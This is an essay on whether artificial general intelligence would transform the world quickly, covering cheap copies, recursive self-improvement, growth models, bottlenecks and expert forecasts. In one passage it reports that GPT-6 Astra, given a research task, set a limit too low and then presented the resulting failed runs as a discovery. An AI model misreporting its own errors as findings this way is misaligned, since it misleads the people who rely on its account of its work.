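# Would artificial general intelligence change the world quickly? Copying, self-improvement, bottlenecks and brain emulation

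## What is claimed, and the steps from human-level AI to a changed world

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at about the level of a skilled person. Mathematicians, economists and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if somebody built one. Some expect it to transform the world within a few years. Others expect it to be more like electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. A few economists expect effects too small to find easily in the national accounts. Several steps lie between a capable machine and a changed world, and most of the argument is about whether one of them would delay the rest.

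### The terms

An AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts, repair its software, and learn an unfamiliar job about as fast as a good new employee. Definitions vary a little. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring the system to outperform the vast majority of workers, especially in office jobs. Neither definition depends on physical work, so a world with AGI might still have few good robots.

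A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but some programs far outperform people at a single task. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of training. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over people in drug design, engineering and law.

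There are two ways to build a machine with human-level ability. Engineers make trained AI by machine learning, adjusting billions of numbers in a program until it does well on examples and exercises. All of today's systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are trained AI. The other way is whole-brain emulation (emulation for short), which no one has done for a human brain. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. For example, an emulation of a tax accountant would remember her clients and share her habits.

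In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which then finds a cheaper way still. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this process could run away, which people now call an intelligence explosion. The beginnings are visible in OpenAI's judgement, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The rating concerns what a model could contribute to AI research, which people still run.

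### What AI could do by December 2026

By December 2026 trained AI had overtaken people in some kinds of intellectual work and was still failing at others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments, and the model acted more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and a computer checked the proof. Models did less well at office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and took roughly 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their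 own research group's regular work, from graphic design to planning experiments, and the best output met 65% of the criteria they would use to judge an employee. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that the next generation of models also missed that standard. By July 2026 the best system did 16.1% of freelance projects as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5% the previous October, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Robots trailed, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, but they were improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on five robot benchmarks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

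A model that scores 65% is still far from doing two-thirds of an employee's work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. In one, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a discovery about the models under test. But the group also dropped one task, making simple charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and the group has partly automated that job. So the economic effect may come in jumps, as one task after another reaches the point where nobody has to redo the work. Even full marks would be limited evidence that a model could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, which a whole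 job seldom is.

### What would count as a changed world

Economic growth is the easiest measure to check. If output grows at a rate *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Small differences in the growth rate lead to very large differences in output within a working life.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 25 years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 times | A common forecast for the United States |
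| 4.06% | 17 | 2.7 times | The United States, 1951–1973 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 11 times | China in its fastest decades |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 times | No country, ever |

Economists usually define "explosive growth" as growth of 30% a year or more. The Industrial Revolution offers some basis for this figure. For many centuries before it, world output grew by a few tenths of a percent a year at most, compared with about 3% in the twentieth century. Another increase of the same proportion would bring growth to around 30%.

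Output is a flawed measure because it counts things at their price. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that the price of an abundant digital good can fall towards zero while its benefit stays immense. Free medical advice of the highest quality might add almost nothing to measured output. It therefore helps to watch two other things.

One is the share of work that machines do. The Remote Labor Index, the source of the freelance figures above, measures what AI could do if clients hired it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the index as the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The labour force participation rate, the fraction of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is a better measure of what has happened to people. It was 62.6% in the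 United States at the start of 2025, and a fall to 30% would be hard to attribute to anything but machines taking over work.

The other is the pace of science, where some forecasts already look too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar reward. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year after the survey. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because it needs no laboratory. A stricter test would be whether new medicines and materials, which now take years of trials, start to arrive in months.

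A change can be enormous on all these measures and still be slow. Britain's output grew by only one or two percent a year in the decades around 1800, yet the great-grandchildren of people alive then lived in a very different world. The median expert in that 2025 survey expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a very large change, but it could happen without explosive growth.

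### Five steps, and who needs which

The route from a capable machine to a changed world has five steps.

1. Human-level ability: a trained AI or an emulation can do the intellectual work of a skilled person.
2. Many cheap, fast copies: computers run that mind in great numbers, for less than a person's wage.
3. AI that improves AI: the copies do AI research, and their successors are more able than they are.
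4. Higher output: all this thinking turns into more goods, services and inventions.
5. Use throughout society: firms, hospitals, courts and governments change how they work in order to use it.

Each step can stall for its own reasons. A model may pass every exam and still need someone to check its work. Copies need chips and electricity, though current trends support the view that change will be fast. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, and that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. AI research may get harder faster than the researchers improve. Output may depend on some task that machines cannot do. And a hospital can own an excellent diagnostic system for years before it reorganises any of its wards around it.

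*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario and the best-known version of the fast view, requires all five steps to happen in quick succession. In Second Thoughts' summary, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its own laboratory, with a large number of AI researchers overseeing the experiments. The scenario relies most on AI improving AI, because a sufficiently intelligent machine might find ways around the obstacles at the later steps.

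Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who call AI a "normal technology", accept that it may matter as much as electricity but expect the change to be slow. They argue that laboratory research can't produce superintelligence without long experience of real use, and that use won't spread faster than it did for earlier technologies. They also expect people to keep supervising the copies of an AI, which would limit the benefit of the copies' speed. Many growth economists would instead place the obstacle at the step to higher output, where the tasks AI does badly limit the value of the tasks it does well.

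A fast change might not require self-improvement. Even if the copies never got any cleverer, they could still design products, run factories and do research in every field, and the extra output would pay for more computers to run more copies. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023 and found that growth can keep accelerating if machines take over both production and research. Emulated brains are the clearest example, because a copied accountant is only as clever as the original. If emulations could remake an economy, a fast change would not require superintelligence. Someone who doubts that change would be fast therefore needs an argument about output and use, as well as one against an intelligence explosion.

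### What forecasters expect

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to rates that no country has ever had. Many of the best-known ones date from 2024, when forecasters reasoned from GPT-4, and are now dated. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, because most of the tasks within AI's reach were either low in value or not yet reliably automatable. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used estimates of which tasks GPT-4 could perform and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points. In the same year, Korinek modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapsed. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. The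 range did not narrow in 2025. Karger and colleagues, who collect all these figures, also include Alexander Arnon's projection of less than 0.04 points a year in the long run.

Professional forecasters in 2026 expected American growth to stay close to its recent rate. The 32 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected the economy to grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports that in December the large banks forecast growth of 1.9% to 2.5% for 2027, after 2.6% in 2026. Some of that growth comes from building data centres, which would raise output for a while even if they went unused. But The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 69% of chief economists polled by the World Economic Forum expected AI to bring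 meaningful productivity gains within a year. If explosive growth began before 2030, nearly all of these forecasters would be wrong by a wide margin.

One explanation for the gap is that the two groups have different AI systems in mind. O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI researchers anticipate AGI while economists, with a few exceptions, do not, and that the low estimates consider only models of GPT-4's generation. If this fully explained the gap, economists asked to assume much better AI would raise their forecasts steeply.

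Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete. Respondents first forecast the American growth they expected, then forecast it again assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI completes years of research in months or days and surpasses every freelance software engineer and paralegal, while robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people do these things today. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

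| Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | As expected | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even if something close to AGI exists by 2030, the median economist expects growth two decades later to be slower than in the postwar boom. The American economy would still be about 25% larger in 2050 than in the ordinary forecast, a gap roughly equal to its growth since 2016. The same economists expect labour force participation to drop to 55% in the rapid case, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. The most common reason for expecting so little growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise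 productivity. Others pointed to ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the organisers' summary, adds that several economists saw no precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed country, and that the respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to base them on scientific breakthroughs.

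The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The analysis of the pooled forecasts also capped growth at 10% a year, although some of the AI experts had forecast well above that, so it cannot show how high the most extreme forecasts go. The 14% is probably out of date too, since it predates most of the progress of 2026. The 3.5% is less out of date, because it already assumes that progress. When Karger and colleagues separated the sources of disagreement about the long run, beliefs about what very capable AI would do to an economy explained more of it than beliefs about how fast AI will improve. O'Neill's explanation can therefore be only part of the reason for the disagreement.

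## What many cheap, fast copies could do without becoming any smarter

In 2019 the blogger George3d6 argued that AGI would be nearly useless because the world already has about eight billion general intelligences, and hardly anyone thinks it needs more. An employer can hire most of these people for less than $2 an hour, and they learn new skills and use very little energy. If mental labour were scarce, George3d6 reasoned, its price would soar, and hundreds of millions of capable people would not be struggling to find work. A world of 70 billion people would not obviously be much better off than one of 7 billion, so billions of artificial minds might not help much either.

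George3d6 doubted that anyone could recognise a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann without giving it real resources to work with, even if a few dozen such machines might be worth more than millions of ordinary workers. A program that detects cancer can be trained on old medical images, but one meant to cure cancer has to try treatments on patients, and somebody has to pay for that before knowing whether the program is any good. George3d6 concluded that tools and resources are scarcer than minds, and that an AGI would have to wait for them just as people do. Bronze Age smiths were clever enough to make steel, but they had no furnace hot enough and no trade routes to bring the materials. If Max Planck had never lived, other physicists with the same instruments would probably have reached quantum mechanics a few years later.

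Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied point by point. He agreed that ten times as many brains would not bring ten times as much progress, but thought they would still bring much more progress. Artificial minds could also have the advantage in speed, cost, quality and coordination. He thought speed, low cost and coordination would be enough to transform the world, even if the machines were no smarter than he was. He accepted that AI would eventually run into limits such as the speed of factory robots or of DNA synthesis, but saw a lot of room for improvement before then.

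### Are minds plentiful?

The argument from wages is the weakest part of the objection. People work for $2 an hour in places where schools, machinery and good employers are rare, so their wages are a poor measure of the value of skilled work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts capital's share of income at about a third, which leaves most of the rest for labour. Firms would not pay that much for something they could get anywhere for almost nothing. An unemployed farm labourer cannot work as a chip designer without years of training. A tenfold increase in population, to 70 billion, would also require ten times as much food and housing, which is a large part of why it sounds unattractive.

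Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* imagines a machine that makes instant copies of people. A copy of a chip designer would be an adult with all the original's skills, ready to start work the same day. According to Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, such a machine might let the economy double every year or even every month until it reached its limits. Over the last century, it doubled every few decades. An employer could also choose whom to copy. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. A laboratory that copied its best scientist a thousand times would avoid this problem, but the copies would all have the same blind spots.

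The number of copies could be large from the start. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if a brain does about 10¹⁵ computations a second and AI software is as efficient as a brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by a factor of 10,000, so the 10 million could be 100,000 or a billion. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. Each copy could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee.

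George3d6's worry about testing applies mostly to superintelligence. A machine of ordinary ability can be tested like a new employee, on jobs that somebody else knows how to check. The point about tools is much stronger, because extra minds would be idle if they had to share a fixed number of furnaces and microscopes. But people make those tools, and if machines could make them too, the number would not stay fixed. How much a world full of copies could achieve therefore depends on how long fast minds would have to wait for the physical world and how quickly they could build more tools.

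### A room where time runs faster

In a thought experiment by the essayist Gwern, speed is worth surprisingly little to a person, though it sounds like the most dramatic advantage on Kokotajlo's list. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* borrows a device from a Japanese cartoon, a room whose door opens once a day while a full year passes inside. Someone who enters on Monday and leaves on Tuesday has had 365 days to think.

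People in the room still age a year for every year they spend there, so a student could come out with a dozen PhDs after only a few weeks had passed outside, but she would be decades older. She could have studied for the same number of years outside, in far more comfort. Nothing enters or leaves while the door is shut, so if a researcher's hard drive fails in the first week and there is no spare, the rest of the year may be lost. Research also depends on conversation, and a small group with no outside critics can spend months on a mistake that a colleague outside would have spotted in one conversation.

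Some people would still pay for the room. Hedge funds could send in their analysts and beat their competitors by a day, and a software company could fix a year's worth of bugs overnight. Engineers could test how well a material holds up over a century in just over three months. Gwern nevertheless expects a world with many such rooms to look much like the present one, with sudden bursts of progress in a few fields.

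An AI or an emulated brain running 365 times faster than a person would be in a better position. It could stay connected to the internet. A web page that takes one second to load would feel like a six-minute wait, which is annoying but much easier to bear than a year of silence. Meanwhile, it could work on something else, or slow to normal speed to save computing power. Power stations and chip factories outside would keep it supplied. It would not age while earning the twelve PhDs. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of fast minds are picturing somebody locked in the room.

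### What waiting does to a fast project

Even a connected AI has to wait for patients to recover, concrete to set and crops to grow. Computer engineers have a rule for this kind of situation, called Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time, and the overall speed-up is

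1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

If a four-year project consists of two years of thinking and two years of waiting for results, thinking at 365 times normal speed would shorten it to two years and two days. Infinitely fast thinking would save only two more days, so faster thinking alone could at most halve the project's length.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thought is 365 times faster | Speed-up if thought is infinitely fast |
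|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.99 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.8 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 79 times | 100 times |

A mathematician's work is close to the bottom row and a farmer's is close to the top. This fits what happened by the end of 2026, when AI was solving famous mathematical problems but had not yet changed most physical industries.

The law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many can run at once, so the number of copies matters more here than their speed. A thousand teams could each finish a four-year project in two years, if they had a thousand sets of equipment. They could also shorten a project by running its tests in parallel. Engineers normally launch one rocket, watch it explode, and try again the following year. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu suggests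 that they could launch tens or hundreds of different designs at about the same time and learn as much in one round as they otherwise would in several. This would waste a lot of rockets, but a much richer economy could afford it. Better simulations might also replace some tests. Clancy calls much of this speculative, and parallel testing clearly works better for rockets than for a disease that takes ten years to develop.

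Gwern also applies the law to the people who use AI. If the tools keep getting faster and the person does not, the person's share of the time a task takes approaches 100%. An AGI that used the tools only slightly better would then give its owner an advantage, and competitors would have a strong reason to take people out of the process. This argument counts against the view, held by some writers, that a person with excellent specialised tools will always do better than an independent AGI.

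### When firms can build their own workers

However fast an AGI can think, someone still has to mine the ore, make the bricks and assemble the parts to build a furnace. A factory owner can order more lathes but not more trained adults, and a lathe is worth little without someone to operate it. AGI would change this if it could also control robots. Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that artificial labour does a worker's job, but its owner can buy and accumulate it like any other capital.

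A short calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that machines can do all work, including the work of building machines. Each unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year. People save and invest a share *s* of the output, and a share *d* of the capital wears out. A capital stock *K* then produces *AK*, of which *sAK* becomes new capital, while *dK* is lost. Dividing the net gain by *K* gives

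growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*,

or, in words, the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation.

| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% | 21 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 5% | 12% | 6.3 |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |

The figures in the first row are close to those of a rich country today, which has roughly three dollars of capital for every dollar it produces in a year. But a country that still needs human workers could not keep growing at 3.3% just by saving. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Output per unit of capital, *A*, falls from 0.33 to 0.21 because there are too few people to use the new machines, and the capital stock's growth falls from 3.3% to 0.25%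 a year. If the machines need no people, *A* can stay constant and growth can continue at the same rate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why machines have not multiplied explosively in the past. The capital stock has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, but capital earns only about a quarter of all income, so accumulating capital alone explains little of modern growth. Most of that growth has come from better ways of doing things. An economy that could build its own workers could grow quickly without any new inventions.

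Growth depends mainly on *A*, because saving can't exceed 100% of output and depreciation is fairly small, while *A* has no upper limit. If *A* were 0.1, an economy that consumed nothing would grow at only 5% a year. If it were 2, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow at 35%. Trammell and Korinek explain that when the output consists of machines, *A* is the number of machines a machine can build in a year. An economy that saves half its output needs an *A* of 0.7 to reach explosive growth of 30%, so its capital would have to produce output worth as much as itself in about 17 months. If better technology also raised *A* over time, growth would speed up. In Trammell and Korinek's example, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

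### How fast could machines build machines?

An AGI that could only do office work would need robots to build a factory. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that they would follow soon after AGI. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require a good grasp of space, movement and physical objects. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Binder thinks the missing part is a competent controller. This is plausible, but robots in 2026 still could do much less than a general factory worker, and nobody has yet shown that a model able to do every office job can also repair a pump.

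If Binder is right about robots, they would be cheap compared with people. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But *A* concerns the whole economy, and a robot also needs steel, electricity, buildings and chips. To estimate how quickly all of these could expand together, Binder used American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each owns. Binder replaced the human workers with robots and computers, kept everything else as it was in 2017, and used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that reproduces itself fastest and calculate its growth rate.

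Physical output could double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Binder's more detailed calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives doubling times of 9 to 14 months with full reinvestment, depending on how many hours the factories run, and 1.2 to 2.2 years with a more ordinary split between saving and consumption. These figures include an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and allow for poorer ores. Even with robots ten times as expensive, ten times as much computing needed per worker, and factories running only their present hours, the economy still doubled in a little over two years.

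These numbers apply to a robot economy that has already been built. Today's economy has far too many restaurants and far too few machine-tool factories to grow that fast. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double for the first time after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Prices of physical goods might rise in the early years as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

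Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that factories for the most advanced chips are extremely complicated and take years to expand, even with unlimited money. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a robot economy needs, so it could start building extra capacity early, but conceded that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. The objection seems more serious for the first few doublings than for the long run. Less advanced chips are easier to make in quantity, but the copies need good ones.

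Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. An economy can grow without consumers as long as somebody wants to keep investing. If two countries started out equal, each with a stock of machines that could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the other after two years. Rivalry between governments or firms could therefore keep saving high long after people had enough cars, but without it, people might choose slower growth.

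Saving could also fall short in the early years because automation reduces the wages of workers, who do some of the saving that pays for new machines. Edhan and Hellman use the term "breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income of capital and artificial labour alone can pay for further automation. For example, suppose continued automation requires $30 billion of investment a year and the owners of machines save 40% of their income. If the machines earn $60 billion a year, the owners save $24 billion and workers have to supply the other $6 billion. Once the machines earn $75 billion, the owners can pay for all of it. Edhan and Hellman find that a shift of income towards the owners can help bring about breakaway even if the latest round of automation slightly lowers output. Their model gives the conditions for breakaway but doesn't predict when it would happen.

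In nearly all the growth models that Trammell and Korinek reviewed, fully automating production would sharply raise growth even if people still did the research. The models differ on how far growth would accelerate. Natural resources are the main reason for caution, because machines can't build more land. But resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the ground. In one model with a fixed supply of land, technology that improves by 1% a year produces long-run growth of about 1.5% a year while people are still necessary, and about 20% when machines can replace them and land accounts for 5% of income. If resources became much harder to replace as the economy grew, growth would eventually slow down.

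### The long record of 2% growth

From 1870 to 2010, however, American output per person grew by an average of 1.96% a year, according to Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown*. During that time, factories and homes switched to electricity, chemists created whole new industries, and computers took over calculations that had employed rooms full of people. These revolutions changed daily life enormously, but growth stayed at about 2%, and Clancy observes that it would be hard to find any of them on a chart of economic growth.

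Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting for at least ten years. A decade of growth at 20% a year would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. Assuming AI that can do most or all of the work people do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

Besiroglu argues that growth has held steady at 2% because none of the earlier inventions could create more workers. For most of history, a larger population had more ideas, the ideas raised production, and the extra production fed a larger population, so growth accelerated over thousands of years. The acceleration stopped in the twentieth century because human populations can't grow by more than a few percent a year, however rich they become. Electric motors didn't change that, but AGI would, because people could spend money to create more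 workers and researchers directly. Besiroglu also mentions China, South Korea and other Asian economies that grew by 10% a year or more. They show that a modern economy can physically expand that fast, although they were mostly catching up with technology that existed elsewhere.

Clancy accepts that the mechanism could work but doubts that AI would differ so sharply from earlier automation. Machines took over loading ships and doing arithmetic, and their owners could have built as many of them as they liked. The dockers and human calculators moved to other jobs, and growth continued as before. Clancy adds that the computing power used to train AI grew 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on growth. Besiroglu replies that past machines each replaced a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around them. An AI that could do anything a person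 can might take over many tasks at once.

Much of the disagreement is about whether machines will do all the work or only most of it. The growth calculations above assume all of it, and automating most tasks might raise output far less. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", rather than any single obstacle, to hold back explosive growth. One industry might lack a material, another might need a licence, and customers elsewhere might insist on dealing with a person. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. The 2% record gives that prediction some support, because every earlier wave of automation left plenty for people to do. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a future wave didn't.

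The two sides may also be measuring different things. Binder calculates physical output, while the historical record is of output valued at market prices, where very cheap goods add little to the total. Factories might therefore double their production every year while measured growth rose much less.

Neither measure has shown much sign of a change so far. The economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests for an approaching explosion, such as a rising growth rate and a rapidly rising share of computers in the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek report that the tests were still negative on data up to 2025, and that the supply chains for robots and computers showed little evidence of a takeoff either. They add that growth figures would give little warning if the change began with AI doing research.

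## When AI research speeds itself up, and when it fades

Copies of a human-level AI could do research on any subject, but AI research is unusual because its results improve the researchers. Discovering a new drug doesn't make an AI better at discovering the next one. If it discovers how to run AI with less computing power, though, the same chips can run more copies of it, and those copies may find the next saving sooner. But each saving is likely to be harder to find than the last. Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on which effect is stronger.

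### Good's argument

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed the cleverest people at all intellectual work would also be better than they are at designing machines. Since people designed the first such machine, it could design one better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called the first machine in this series "the last invention that man need ever make".

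In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified a further assumption in the argument, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the improvement shrinks from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and keeps halving, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, even though each one still builds a better one, as Good described.

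Chalmers thinks shrinking improvements are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but still finds it plausible that improvements wouldn't shrink. A 10% gain in ability might lead to breakthroughs that improve the next system by much more than 10%. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but could design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. The improvements also don't have to continue at that rate forever, because a hundred or so steps might be enough to reach superintelligence. The argument does require that the method used to make the first AI is easy to improve, which may not be true of copying a brain.

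### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that one success at the start of computing is poor evidence about a hundred generations of machines, because Turing worked before anybody had made the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. This second point matters less, because Chalmers's argument works just as well if the quantity that grows is skill at programming AI. The first point seems right, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

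Thorstad grants that machines may reach human level, but he thinks that anyone who predicts sustained, accelerating growth after that needs extraordinary evidence. World population growth had been accelerating for a long time when a famous 1960 model predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion has the same shape: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the end of such a curve but a weaker reason to distrust the beginning, and a thousandfold rise followed by a plateau would still change the world.

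Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip companies had to increase their research effort eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep computing power doubling at the same pace, whereas Bostrom had assumed that their effort stayed roughly constant.

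The chip figures can also support the other side. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of transistors. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, and their research output had grown in line with their transistors, that output would have grown much faster than the difficulty did. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, but that doesn't settle whether they get harder quickly enough to stop an explosion.

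Thorstad would object that more transistors do not make a proportionately better researcher. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. These gains look linear partly because of the scales used to measure them. Each 400-point gain in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Copying also avoids much of the problem. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, even if none of them is cleverer.

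Thorstad also objects that AI research faces bottlenecks and physical limits. Amdahl's law applies again to the bottlenecks, since the slowest steps of the research would limit the speed of the whole. As for physical limits, transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter less to a "software" explosion, which would need no new chips, although even software must eventually approach the best possible performance. The bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automated research to bring rapid exponential progress, but accepts that slow experiments, scarce data or a shortage of hardware could prevent it.

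### A number for the feedback

The number *r* measures how strong the feedback is. It is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total amount of AI research ever done doubles. Efficiency here is the amount of work an AI does with a given amount of computing.

Suppose that AI does all AI research and the stock of chips is fixed. To double efficiency, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the chips can also run twice as many researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

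time for the next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the last one.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next four take 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.8 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and the next four take 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 and 19.7 months.

| Gain in efficiency | Time if *r* = 1.2 | Time if *r* = 1 | Time if *r* = 0.7 |
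|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 11 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 32 times | 24 months | 30 months | 59 months |
| About 1,000 times | 38 months | 60 months | 27 years |
| About 1 million times | 50 months | 10 years | 550 years |

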